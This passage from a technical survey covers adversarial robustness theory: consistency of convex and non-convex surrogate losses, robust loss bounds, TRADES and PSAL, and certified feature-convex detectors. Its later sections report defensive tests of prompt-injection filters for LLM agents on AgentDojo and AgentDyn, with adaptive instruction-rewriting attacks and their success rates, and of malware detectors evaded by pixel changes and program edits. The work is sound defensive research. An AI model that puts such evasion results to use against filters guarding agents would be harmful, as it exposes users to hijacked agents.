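Bao and colleagues' results come from a corrigendum that replaced their whole 2020 paper. The original used a wrong definition of calibration, which compared a detector's loss at an input with the lowest loss achievable at any input. The correct definition uses the lowest loss achievable at the same input. The difference matters for linear detectors because, if x is closer to the origin than epsilon, every w of length 1 gives it a score inside the middle band, so the robust 0-1 loss at x is always 1. Under the wrong definition, every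 detector would appear to do badly there.

The negative result for convex losses still holds after the correction, with only a few constants changed in its proof. The corrigendum also updated the simulations, added a positive result for convex losses under Massart's noise condition, and withdrew a claim that calibration always implies consistency.

### Neural networks

Linear detectors are a narrow class, and Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, extended the negative result to a much broader one. They consider the loss that adversarial training uses, the largest value of φ within the attack set, for any φ that is convex and never rises with the margin. They prove that this loss is not calibrated for a class of detectors that meets two requirements:

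- The class contains the detector that scores every input 0.
- For each input, some detector in the class gives the whole attack set positive scores, and another gives it negative scores.

Awasthi and colleagues allow only inputs farther than epsilon from the origin. Neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units meet both requirements on these inputs. (A ReLU unit outputs 0 when its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged.) The requirements do not limit the result to small networks.

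Researchers disagree about how to count a score of exactly 0. Awasthi and colleagues count it as an error for both classes, so in their analysis the network that outputs 0 everywhere has a robust error of 1. Meunier and colleagues object that this convention makes convex losses fail even without an attacker. If all inputs lie at one point and half are malicious, a score of 0 minimises every convex loss, but the convention gives it an error rate of 1, and the lowest possible rate is 1/2.

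The conclusion for ReLU networks does not depend on the convention. Suppose a network has both positive and negative scores within the attacker's reach of some input with eta = 1/2, and its output weights are divided by n. As n grows, all its scores near that input approach 0, and the worst-case convex loss there approaches its minimum, φ(0). The signs of the scores do not change, so the attacker can still cause errors on both classes for every n.

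Awasthi and colleagues suggest that badly chosen surrogates may partly explain why networks are much less accurate under attack than on ordinary data. The theorem does not establish this. Even the best robust detector may have a high robust error if the attack sets of the two classes overlap. Testing the suggestion would require training the same network against the same attack, once with a convex loss and once with a non-convex one.

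### Why checking each input separately is not enough

Calibration and consistency are equivalent on fixed data, where the score at one input does not affect the loss at another. Under attack, the loss at x depends on the scores throughout A(x), and neighbouring attack sets overlap. Suppose that half of the inputs are malicious and lie at 0, half are benign and lie at 1, and the attacker can move either kind by up to 0.5. Considered separately, the malicious inputs can have nearly zero loss if the detector gives a very high score to everything between -0.5 and 0.5, and the benign inputs can if it gives a very low score to everything between 0.5 and 1.5. But both attack sets contain the point 0.5, which can have only one score. If that score is a, the average loss is at least [φ(a) + φ(-a)]/2, which for cross-entropy is at least 0.693.

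Meunier and colleagues prove the first half of this argument more generally. An attacker does not change the lowest conditional risk at a single input, because a detector can always give the whole attack set the same score. A calibration analysis therefore cannot reveal conflicts between inputs.

A loss must still be calibrated to be consistent, because a distribution can place all its inputs at one point, and for such a distribution the two properties coincide. Meunier and colleagues show that no convex loss is calibrated under attack, so none is consistent. They also show that some shifted non-convex losses are calibrated, but proving that a calibrated loss is consistent takes a separate argument, and they could not prove it for these losses.

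Frank and Niles-Weed later supplied the proof for detectors that can be any function. Their condition for consistency is one that Meunier and colleagues had already shown to be necessary for calibration, so consistency and calibration are equivalent for losses that meet Frank and Niles-Weed's assumptions.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that no continuous loss of the margin is consistent for linear detectors under attack, and that taking the worst case over the attack set does not help if the loss never rises with the margin. These results cover the ramp loss as well as all convex losses.

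In their proof, the inputs lie on a disc, and a line through the centre determines the labels. Some labels are then flipped at random, with a different probability for each class. These probabilities are chosen so that the original line still has the lowest robust error of any line, but minimising the surrogate gives a line far from it. The attacker is not the only cause of failure here, because a consistent loss can also fail on fixed data when the set of allowed classifiers is restricted.

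Simulations have given mixed results. Awasthi and colleagues found that many calibrated losses were not consistent on their simulated data. Bao and colleagues reported that calibrated losses appeared consistent on two data sets that do not meet the conditions under which Awasthi and colleagues had proved consistency. There is a distribution on which every continuous loss fails, but these tests do not show how common such distributions are in practice.

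### How artificial is the counterexample?

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) calls the counterexample's distribution "a single, atypical distribution". Malicious and benign inputs are identically distributed, so no detector does better than chance even without an attacker, and nobody would deploy one on such data. The score function is also peculiar in that it is constant except at one point.

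The exceptional point is the easiest feature to remove. A score that dips smoothly from 0.01 to -0.01 in a small region around the centre gives the same result, because every malicious input can be moved into the dip and every benign input can be moved out of it. A neural network could closely approximate such a function.

Exact balance between the classes matters in the limit, but much less for a detector whose training has stopped at some positive excess loss. Suppose that all the inputs lie at one point and 51% are malicious. The lowest possible robust error is 49%, which a detector achieves by flagging everything within the attacker's reach. A detector that scores this point -0.01 and everything around it 0.01 has a robust error of 100%, yet its excess logistic loss is only 0.0052. Any detector that gives scores of both signs within reach of the point has an excess loss of at least 0.0002,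 so an excess below that value rules out such detectors. Until training gets below it, the robust error could still be 100%.

Convex losses can fail even when the two classes do not overlap before the attack. In the example with malicious inputs at 0 and benign inputs at 1, a detector can classify every unmoved input correctly. But when the attacker can move both kinds by 0.5, the lowest robust cross-entropy is 0.693 and the lowest robust error is 1/2. A detector that reverses the classes might give inputs below 0.5 a score of -0.01 and all others a score of 0.01. It is wrong about every input, moved or not, yet its excess robust cross-entropy is only 0.005. If the attacker could move inputs by only 0.49, some detector could reach a robust cross-entropy near zero, and the reversed detector's excess would be 0.698.

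Frank finds the same kind of threshold for a more natural distribution, in which each class follows a bell curve with the same spread but a different mean. Convex losses are inconsistent when epsilon is at least half the distance between the means, because the attacker can then make the two distributions identical, and they are consistent below that value. Frank also cites a distribution on which convex losses are inconsistent for every epsilon above zero, even though the best detector without an attacker is unique.

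The bell-curve case requires an attacker strong enough to erase the difference between the classes. If only malicious inputs move, the attacker has to move them the whole distance between the means instead of half of it, and they are then distributed exactly like benign inputs. A planted instruction that still has to make an agent send money may not be able to get that close to an ordinary sentence. It has a better chance if the filter's summary of a sentence leaves out the details that distinguish the two.

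All these examples show that a bad detector can have a nearly minimal loss. The proofs do not show whether gradient descent would find such a detector.

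## When do convex losses still work under attack, and what can replace them?

No convex loss is consistent under attack for every distribution, but a simpler guarantee holds for every distribution and every detector:

robust error ≤ (robust surrogate risk) / φ(0).

Frank proves it one input at a time. If the attacker can move a malicious input to a point where the detector misses it, the score there is 0 or lower, so the largest loss in the attack set is at least φ(0). The same holds for a benign input that the attacker can turn into a false alarm. Dividing the largest loss by φ(0), which is ln 2 for cross-entropy, therefore gives at least 1 for every input that counts as an error and at least 0 for every other input. The argument only requires a loss that is never negative and never rises with the margin. It works for attack sets of any shape, including those for a text filter where only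 malicious inputs move.

The bound is useful when training can bring the loss close to zero. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with malicious inputs between 1 and 2, benign inputs between -2 and -1, and epsilon equal to 0.5. The score f(x) = 10x then has a margin of at least 5 wherever the attacker moves an input. The largest cross-entropy is 0.0067, so the robust error is at most 1.0%. A steeper score would reduce the bound further. If every malicious input is more than 2 epsilon from every benign one, some detector can bring the loss as close to zero as we like. If only malicious inputs move, a distance of more than epsilon is enough.

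### The lowest cross-entropy that any detector can reach

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, calculate the lowest possible robust cross-entropy on a given set of examples. They build a conflict graph, which links a malicious example to a benign one whenever their attack sets share a point. Let q_i be the lowest probability that the detector gives to example i's true label at any point in that example's attack set. At a shared point, the probabilities of "malicious" and "benign" add up to 1, so the q values of two linked examples add up to at most 1.

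These constraints are the only ones. Given any q values that satisfy them, we can build a detector that achieves them by setting p at each point to the largest q among the malicious examples that can reach it. The lowest robust cross-entropy is therefore the solution of

minimise the average of -ln q_i, subject to q_i ≤ 1 and q_i + q_j ≤ 1 for every linked pair.

This problem is convex, so an algorithm can find its exact minimum. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote one that takes tens of seconds on standard image datasets and is up to 3,000 times faster than a general-purpose solver.

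For example, suppose one malicious example is linked to three benign ones. The best values are q = 0.25 for the malicious example and 0.75 for the others, with an average loss of 0.562. Dividing by ln 2 gives a bound of 81% on the robust error. A detector that never flags the shared points has a robust error of only 25%, because it misses the malicious example but classifies the three benign ones correctly.

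Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to pairs of image classes with 5,000 training images each, measuring the attacker's limit as a straight-line distance over all pixels. The lowest possible cross-entropy stayed at zero up to a distance of about 3.0 for MNIST digits and 4.0 for CIFAR10 photographs. The attacker's limit in the earlier CIFAR10 tests, 8 out of 255 per colour value, allows a distance of at most 1.74 if colour values are scaled between 0 and 1. This is well below 4.0, so overlap between the attack sets of training images does not prevent a low loss for the CIFAR10 pair at that limit.

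The minimum loss can be zero on a sample but above zero for the whole population. When Bhagoji and colleagues added more images, the minimum rose. In simulations with Gaussian data, the population's minimum was higher than the sample's, and the difference grew with the number of features. With many features, the examples are so far apart that their attack sets rarely overlap, even when the underlying distributions do.

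They also compared trained networks with the minimum at distances where the minimum is well above zero. The table gives the robust cross-entropy for two classes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

| | Distance 4.6, training images | Distance 4.6, new images | Distance 5.0, training images | Distance 5.0, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.349 | 0.348 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
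| The same with soft labels | 0.326 | 0.331 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Lowest possible | 0.305 | | 0.401 | |

Soft labels replace the hard training labels with the probabilities that the best possible detector would give, with a minimum probability for the true class. They closed about half of the gap at distance 4.6 and nearly two thirds at 5.0. A larger network also helped, reducing the loss at 5.0 from 0.45 to 0.42, but changing the activation function made no significant difference. The true losses may be higher than those measured, because the tests used AutoAttack, which may not find the worst input.

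The universal bound is almost uninformative here. At a distance of 4.6, the lowest possible loss, 0.305, only limits the robust error to 44%, while flagging every input would give 50%. But adversarial training reached a loss within 0.044 of that minimum, so a guarantee based on excess loss might be more informative.

### When the best robust detector is unique

In the counterexample with both classes spread over the same ball, a classifier with a tiny excess loss could still have an excess robust error of 50 percentage points. Frank identifies the distributions on which this can happen, provided the data has a density, so that no region of zero volume has positive probability.

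The condition concerns the best sets, meaning the sets of inputs flagged by the detectors with the lowest robust error. Two best sets are equivalent if every set between them is also best. A set is between them if it contains every input that is in both and only inputs that are in at least one. The best detector is unique up to degeneracy if all the best sets are equivalent. This definition ignores differences that cannot affect the robust error. For instance, if the classes are more than 2 epsilon apart, it does not matter which points a detector flags in the part of the gap that no attacker can reach.

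Frank proves that a convex loss that is consistent on fixed data stays consistent under attack exactly when the best robust detector is unique in this sense. The ball fails this condition because flagging everything and flagging nothing are both best, with a robust error of 1/2, but flagging everything except the centre, which lies between them, has a robust error of 1.

An equivalent condition involves an attacker who must move the inputs before seeing the detector and chooses the moves that force the highest error rate. Let eta* be the probability that an input is malicious, given its position after the move. The best robust detector is unique exactly when, under some best attack of this kind, inputs with eta* = 1/2 have probability zero.

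This condition explains the threshold in the earlier bell-curve example. Suppose the two classes are equally common, both have a standard deviation of 1, and their means are -1 (benign) and 1 (malicious). For epsilon below 1, the best attack moves every malicious input down by epsilon and every benign input up by epsilon. The attacked inputs still form two bell curves, with means closer together, and eta* is 1/2 only at 0.

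| Epsilon | Distance between the means after the attack | Lowest robust error | Share of moved inputs with eta* between 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 15.9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30.9% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 46.0% | 68% |
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 100% |

Convex losses are still consistent at epsilon = 0.9, but most of the moved inputs are nearly balanced, so the excess loss must be very small to give a useful bound on the error. At epsilon = 1, every moved input is balanced and convex losses are no longer consistent.

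Convex losses can also be consistent for every epsilon, as in Frank's example of two bell curves with the same mean and different spreads. It is still unknown in general which realistic distributions have a unique best robust detector.

### From excess loss to excess robust error

Uniqueness guarantees only that the robust error approaches its minimum as the robust surrogate risk does. In 2025, Frank added a limit for detectors whose excess loss is still positive. It requires the moved inputs to satisfy Massart's noise condition, so that eta* is at least α from 1/2 at essentially every moved input. Then

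excess robust error ≤ [(3+√5)/2] × (excess robust surrogate risk) / [φ(0) - H(1/2-α)],

where H(eta) is again the lowest conditional risk at eta.

For cross-entropy with α = 1/4, which means eta* is never between 0.25 and 0.75, the denominator is φ(0) − H(1/4) = 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131. The first factor is 2.618, so the constant is about 20. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore allows an excess robust error of up to 0.20.

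One of Frank's examples has this value of α. Half of the inputs lie on the left, where 25% are malicious, and half lie on the right, where 75% are. The two groups are at least 2 epsilon apart, so a detector can give the same score to every point reachable from one side. The attacker then gains nothing by moving the inputs, so the best attack leaves them in place and eta* is 0.25 or 0.75. The lowest robust error is 25%, and the lowest robust cross-entropy is 0.562. For a detector with a robust cross-entropy of 0.572, the new bound limits robust error to 45%, compared with 83% from the universal bound.

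The proof shows why balanced inputs cause the trouble. Let x' be the point to which the best attack moves a malicious input x. There are three cases:

1. The detector misses x', or it catches every input in the attack set. The attacker gains nothing by choosing another point, so the fixed-data bound applies at x'.
2. The detector gives x' a score of at least some value β, but misses another input in the attack set. The loss at the missed input is at least φ(0) and the loss at x' is at most φ(β), so the largest loss in the attack set is well above the loss at x'.
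3. The detector gives x' a score between 0 and β, and misses another input in the attack set. The two losses may be almost equal, but eta* is far from 1/2 at x', so a score close to 0 has a conditional risk well above the minimum.

For cross-entropy with α = 1/4, β is 0.10. Each error in case 2 adds at least 0.050 to the excess loss, and each error in case 3 adds at least 0.081. The malicious inputs in the ball counterexample are like those in case 3, except that their eta* is 1/2, so a score near 0 adds almost nothing to the excess loss.

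The constant grows quickly as the moved inputs approach balance.

| Smallest distance of eta* from 1/2 | Constant for cross-entropy | Excess loss needed to limit the excess robust error to 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.1 | 0.0070 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 130 | 0.00038 |
| 0.05 | 523 | 0.00010 |

Frank notes that the factor of 2.618 may not be the best possible. Massart's condition is also hard to verify because it applies to the moved inputs. The original data can satisfy it when the moved data do not, and Frank describes data of this kind for which the best robust detector is not unique. Which original distributions ensure that the moved data satisfy the condition is an open question, except when a detector can avoid all errors under attack.

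The bell curves do not satisfy the condition for any α above zero, because eta* passes continuously through 1/2. For such cases Frank proves another bound, which depends on how much of the moved data is nearly balanced and applies whenever the best robust detector is unique. This bound is so loose that, for the bell curves with epsilon = 0.5, an excess cross-entropy of 10^-8 would still allow an excess robust error of about 51 percentage points. Some of the constants come from the method of proof, so the true relationship may be much tighter.

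### Non-convex losses that pass the test

A defender can avoid these assumptions by choosing a loss that is consistent under attack for every distribution. The test from the previous section requires that some score have a lower expected loss than a score of 0 when eta = 1/2. Two families pass it:

- the ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1-m/ρ)), for any ρ above 0;
- the shifted sigmoid loss, 1/(1+exp(m-τ)), for any τ above 0.

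The ρ-margin loss generalises the earlier ramp loss, which has ρ = 1, and passes for the same reason. The shifted sigmoid moves the ordinary sigmoid to the right by τ. This raises its value at margin 0 above 1/2, while the average of its values at a and -a still approaches 1/2 as a grows. The shifted sigmoid belongs to a family that Meunier and colleagues had identified as promising because its members behave much like the 0-1 loss.

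For a loss that passes the test, Frank's linear bound holds with α = 0, so it needs no assumption about the data. Frank also cites a sharper result for the ρ-margin loss, that the excess robust error is at most the excess robust surrogate risk. The table gives the guarantee for an excess risk of 0.01.

| Loss | φ(0) | Infimum of [φ(a) + φ(-a)]/2 | Largest excess robust error, any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
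| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | no general limit |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | no general limit |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | 11.3% |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 3 | 0.953 | 0.5 | 5.8% |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0% |

These limits apply when the detector can be any function. Zhong also derives useful bounds for the ρ-margin loss when the detector comes from a restricted class. For convex losses and the ordinary sigmoid, however, Zhong proves that no useful bound of this kind exists for most classes used in practice.

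However, these losses are harder to minimise. Suppose the attacker can give a malicious input a margin of -5. The slope of cross-entropy there is -0.99, so gradient descent pushes the score up strongly. The slope of the shifted sigmoid is only -0.0025 with τ = 1 and -0.0003 with τ = 3, and the slopes of the ρ-margin and 0-1 losses are exactly zero. The inputs that the detector gets most badly wrong therefore have little influence on training. Increasing τ improves the guarantee but makes this problem worse.

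The straight-line detectors from the section on fixed data show an advantage and a drawback of replacing cross-entropy with the ρ-margin loss. Of the inputs, 45% are malicious at x = 1, 45% are benign at x = -1 and 10% are malicious at x = -10, and epsilon is 0.5. The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 is lowest for lines such as f(x) = 2x, which are wrong only on the last group and so have a robust error of 10%. Minimising cross-entropy still gives a detector that flags everything, with a robust error of 45%. But if training with the ρ-margin loss starts from f(x) = -2x, every input has a worst-case margin below 0 or above 1, where this loss is flat. Training therefore never moves away from f(x) = -2x, which is wrong on 90% of inputs.

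A larger ρ extends the range of margins where the slope is not zero. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* that a small ρ brings the loss closer to the 0-1 loss, which makes it harder to minimise, but that a large ρ may require scores that the class of detectors cannot produce throughout an attack set. They suggest choosing ρ by testing on held-out data.

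### TRADES and smooth adversarial losses

Most practical alternatives to ordinary adversarial training keep a convex function and change what it is applied to. Hongyang Zhang and others introduced the best known, TRADES, in 2019. Its loss for an input x is

cross-entropy at x + (1/λ) × max over x' in A(x) of [cross-entropy between the detector's probabilities at x and at x'].

The first term rewards accuracy on unmoved inputs. The second penalises changes in the detector's output within the attack set, using the detector's own probabilities at x in place of the true label. If a detector wrongly gives a malicious input p = 0.1 throughout its attack set, the first term is 2.30, but the maximum in the second is only 0.33 because the output doesn't change. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

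Awasthi and colleagues prove that minimising the TRADES loss can produce a poor detector. In their example, the weight vector of a linear detector must have length 1 and all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin. Some line classifies every input correctly under attack, but for every λ the line that minimises the TRADES loss is far from it. The universal bound does not rule this out, because scores between -1 and 1 cannot bring the logistic loss below 0.313.

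Their replacement starts from the largest loss in the attack set. Let m be the margin of the unmoved input and m_low the lowest margin that the attacker can produce. If the slope of φ is never steeper than ν, then

φ(m_low) = φ(m) + [φ(m_low) - φ(m)] ≤ φ(m) + ν(m - m_low).

The right-hand side is the smooth adversarial loss, which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty for how far an attack can lower the margin. For a linear detector the penalty is ν × epsilon × ‖w‖, so the loss stays convex in the weights if φ is convex. However, the upper bound is looser. With m = 2, m_low = -1 and ν = 1, the largest logistic loss is 1.31 and the smooth loss is 3.13.

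Awasthi and colleagues prove a guarantee for any function φ that is never below the ρ-margin loss, including convex functions such as a rescaled logistic loss. The guarantee bounds the excess robust error by the average smooth loss minus the lowest robust ρ-margin risk in the class, plus terms for the minimizability gaps. Because the subtracted risk is measured with a different loss, minimising the smooth loss need not bring the bound to zero.

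In the ball example, suppose the score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is -1/n. The smooth loss is then φ(1/n) + 2ν/n for malicious inputs and φ(-1/n) for benign ones. If φ is convex, the average loss approaches its lowest possible value, φ(0), as n grows, but the robust error stays at 1. A smooth loss built from a convex φ is therefore inconsistent for the same reason as the loss it replaces.

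The guarantee is most useful when some detector in the class makes no errors under attack. Roughly, the robust error is then at most the average smooth loss, which resembles the universal bound. Awasthi and colleagues consider this case realistic for image networks because a network trained on the training and test images together can easily reach 100% accuracy under attack.

They tested the loss in an algorithm called PSAL against a well-tuned version of TRADES from 2020. Both methods were trained without extra data on three image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8, the usual limit. Both methods used the same network design on each collection, and the figures are averages of three runs.

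| Collection | Method | Accuracy, no attack | 40-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | TRADES | 85.34% | 57.90% | 57.05% |
| CIFAR10 | PSAL | 86.63% | 59.01% | 57.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 60.56% | 31.39% | 29.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | PSAL | 62.25% | 34.11% | 30.63% |
| SVHN | TRADES | 93.03% | 61.01% | 57.84% |
| SVHN | PSAL | 94.31% | 63.12% | 58.08% |

Much of PSAL's apparent gain in robustness disappeared against stronger attacks. Its advantage was 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points under PGD but only 0.2 to 0.7 under AutoAttack, and the gain on SVHN was not much larger than the variation between runs. The improvement was clearer without an attack, at 1.3 to 1.7 points.

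These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the leading CIFAR10 network on RobustBench in April 2026 was 16 points more accurate under AutoAttack than PSAL, though it relied on synthetic training data. The ranking of methods also depends on the attack. Bhagoji and colleagues used a much larger attacker's limit on two-class image problems, and there TRADES had a higher robust cross-entropy than ordinary adversarial training.

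Zhong (2025) extends smooth adversarial losses to a family that includes cross-entropy and reports that the resulting method beats the 2020 version of TRADES in every setting tested, with and without an attack. Neither comparison tests whether convexity itself is harmful. PSAL used the convex logistic and exponential functions in these experiments, and TRADES uses cross-entropy. A direct test would train the same network against the same attack, once with a convex loss and once with a ρ-margin or shifted sigmoid loss.

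### A score that is convex in the input

So far, "convex" has described the loss as a function of the score. If the score is also convex as a function of the input, we can prove that a particular malicious input will stay flagged. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) designed detectors around this idea in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, for problems such as spam and malware, where attackers only try to cause misses.

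Their score is f(x) = g(z(x)), where z converts the input into a list of features and g is a convex function of those features. The feature map z must not stretch distances by more than a known factor K. Suppose that the detector flags x, and let s be the slope of g at z(x). The derivation has three steps:

1. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so for any other input x', f(x') ≥ f(x) + s·(z(x') - z(x)).
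2. The last term cannot be lower than -‖s‖ times the distance between z(x') and z(x).
3. That distance is at most K times the distance between x' and x.

Together these give

f(x') ≥ f(x) - K‖s‖ × (distance from x to x').

The right-hand side is positive, and the detector still flags x', whenever the distance is less than

r(x) = f(x) / (K‖s‖).

This r(x), the certified radius, is large when the score is high and changes slowly. The same formula works for several measures of distance if ‖s‖ is chosen to match. For straight-line distance, ‖s‖ is the ordinary length of s. If the attacker can change every feature by up to a fixed amount, ‖s‖ is the sum of the absolute slopes.

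For example, f(x) = x1² + x2² - 1 flags every point outside a circle of radius 1. If z leaves the input unchanged, then K = 1. At (3, 0) the score is 8 and the gradient has length 6, so the certified radius is 8/6, or about 1.33. An attacker would have to move a distance of 2 to reach the circle. The certified radius never exceeds the true distance because f never falls below its tangent plane.

The guarantee covers only misses. A tangent plane limits how far the score can fall but not how far it can rise, so it cannot rule out a benign input becoming a false alarm. A defender can also enlarge every certified radius by adding a constant to the score, but this causes more false alarms. Adding 1 in the example increases the radius at (3, 0) to 1.5, but the detector then flags every point except the origin. Certified radii are therefore meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate.

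Pfrommer and colleagues make g convex by using a ReLU network in which every weight on an earlier layer's output is nonnegative. Sums with such weights preserve convexity, and so does a ReLU. Without a feature map, the unflagged inputs must then form a single convex region, which limits what the detector can represent. Their feature map loosens this limit by giving the network each feature's difference from its average and the absolute value of that difference. The map's K is at most √2 for straight-line distance.

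Researchers have not settled how much the restriction reduces accuracy. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a convex score with no feature map can correctly classify every cat and dog photograph in the CIFAR10 training set. In practice, their network reached only 73.4% accuracy on those photographs. Pfrommer (2023) reports this result in a shorter article, *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, and presents closing the gap as an open problem.

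A certificate avoids the main weakness of adversarial training, that PGD may not find the worst input. If 80% of the malicious inputs in a test set have a certified radius above epsilon, no attack within epsilon can push the miss rate on that set above 20%. Computing a radius requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, which take milliseconds. Randomised smoothing is more general, but it classifies thousands of randomly altered copies of each input, and its certificates hold only with high probability. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies a form of smoothing to malware, altering groups of features at random during both training and use, and estimates a separate radius for each file. The method works with decision trees as well as neural networks.

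Both kinds of certificate hold only for the attacks they assume. A guarantee against small changes may not cover an attacker who rewrites a large part of a file while keeping its function, or who rewords an entire instruction. Some earlier malware detectors used a guarantee that does not depend on distance. Their score never falls when a file gains features, so an attacker who can only add material cannot evade them, however much is added. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails once the attacker can also change what is already in the file.

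## What do tests of malware and malicious-text detectors show?

A detector may miss more adapted inputs than fixed ones because a convex surrogate can fail under attack, but there are other possible causes. Attackers may make changes that the defender left out of training, or the simulated attacker may have searched too weakly to find the worst permitted changes. A weak search during training leaves weaknesses in the detector, and a weak search during testing fails to reveal them. These causes have different remedies, and researchers can distinguish them only by varying one factor while holding the others fixed.

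| Cause of the gap | What to vary on its own | Sign that this cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks absent from training | The kinds or sizes of change open to the attacker | More misses when the attacker can make changes that training left out |
| Weak optimisation | How well the attacker searches among the same changes | More misses with a better search |
| The surrogate | The loss that the defender minimises | Fewer misses with a different loss |

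A low loss under attack would rule out the surrogate as the cause of a detector's failures, without further experiment. By the earlier bound, a detector with a robust cross-entropy of 0.02 is wrong on at most 2.9% of inputs under any permitted attack. Suppose training appears to reach 0.02, but a tester gets 30% of attacks past the detector. Then either the tester used kinds of change not covered in training, the training attack missed the worst inputs, or the detector overfitted to the training examples.

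### Malicious instructions in text

Liu and colleagues trained their text filter on documents, user requests and malicious instructions that a language model wrote based on examples from AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel tasks. AgentDojo therefore resembles the training data, while AgentDyn tests the filter on unfamiliar tools, tasks and attack goals.

After training the filter with weighted cross-entropy, they hardened it by minimising

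α × (loss on altered examples) + (1-α) × (loss on original examples).

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training. They tried nine other values between 0.001 and 0.4, each time starting from the ordinary filter and training it for three more passes through the data.

Liu and colleagues altered the malicious examples in two ways. The feature-space method changes the 2,048 numbers that the filter receives, using one gradient step from a random starting point. It targets the filter's current weaknesses and takes little computation, but the resulting numbers may not correspond to any sentence. The paraphrase method has a language model reword each instruction in seven styles before the extra training starts. This always produces real text, but the language model does not choose the wording to defeat the filter. They compared the two methods because most work on adversarial training and certificates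 assumes that the attacker can change features only by a limited distance. If training on such changes also protects against real rewording, defenders of text filters can use that work.

The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The attacker rewrites each instruction over several rounds, as described earlier. Task completion without an attack measures the harm from false alarms, because an agent often fails when the filter deletes sentences it needs.

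| Filter | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: adaptive attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn: adaptive attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| α = 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| α = 0.01, feature space | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| α = 0.01, paraphrases | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| α = 0.05, feature space | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
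| α = 0.05, paraphrases | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The two methods gave similar results, although the agent usually completed slightly more tasks with paraphrases for the same protection. On AgentDojo, the filter with α = 0.05 and paraphrases stopped every adaptive attack, and the agent still completed 41.7% of its tasks. On AgentDyn, the agent could complete almost no tasks with the same filter. The ordinary filter and every hardened one stopped all the fixed attacks on AgentDojo, so those attacks could not be used to rank the filters.

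Hardening may protect partly by flagging more sentences, which a lower threshold would also do. But lowering the ordinary filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced adaptive attack success on AgentDojo only from 8.0% to 7.3%, while hardening with α = 0.01 roughly halved it.

Small differences on AgentDyn mean little. When Liu and colleagues raised the ordinary filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, task completion without an attack fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. The filter deletes fewer sentences at a higher threshold, which should not make the tasks harder, so most of that drop is probably chance variation in the agent's behaviour. The drop to about 25% at α = 0.01 is similar in size and may also be partly chance, but the drop to 7% or less at α = 0.05 is too large to explain this way.

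The best α also varied with the kind of task. In banking, hardening greatly reduced attack success with almost no drop in completed tasks. Liu and colleagues recommend an α near 0 for tasks on the software platform GitHub, where hardening prevented many tasks from being completed and reduced attack success only slightly. They advise choosing α using validation data from the intended use.

Even the adaptive results can understate the risk. Without a filter, the fixed attack on AgentDojo succeeded in 59.6% of cases and the adaptive one in 52.5%. With a filter called PromptLocate, the rates were 43.8% for the fixed attack and 21.0% for the adaptive one. An attacker could use either attack, so the adaptive search clearly did not find the worst inputs. The 8.0% for Liu and colleagues' ordinary filter is likewise a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

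### Windows malware under two kinds of attack

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested one detector of Windows malware against two very different attackers. The detector converts each program file into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18 network. In most months, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before, so the defender updates the detector monthly, using older labelled files and 500 labelled files from the current month, and tests it on the next month's malware. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the older files, plus half the cross-entropy on the recent ones, plus a small term that encourages the network to represent the two sets of files similarly.

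They set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 1% or 2% on held-out benign files. Such strict caps can push the threshold close to 1. This happened when they used fewer files, so they used 500 recent ones. At such a high threshold, even a detector with low cross-entropy can miss every attack, as detector B would at 0.96.

One attacker knows the network's weights and uses 20 steps of PGD to change every pixel of the image slightly. The altered image does not have to correspond to a working program. The other sees only the detector's score and edits the program file without changing what the program does. To compare the detector's nine versions fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only the files that all nine caught, which numbered between 54 and 541 depending on the month and the false-alarm rate.

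The table gives averages over five test months and the three false-alarm rates. The pixel attacker can change each value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attacks used in training | Evasion by pixel changes | Evasion by program edits | Unaltered malware caught | Estimated share caught after program edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 61% |
| Pixel changes up to 2 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 57% |
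| Pixel changes up to 8 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 52% |
| Program edits, recent files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 66% |
| Program edits, old and recent files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 30% |

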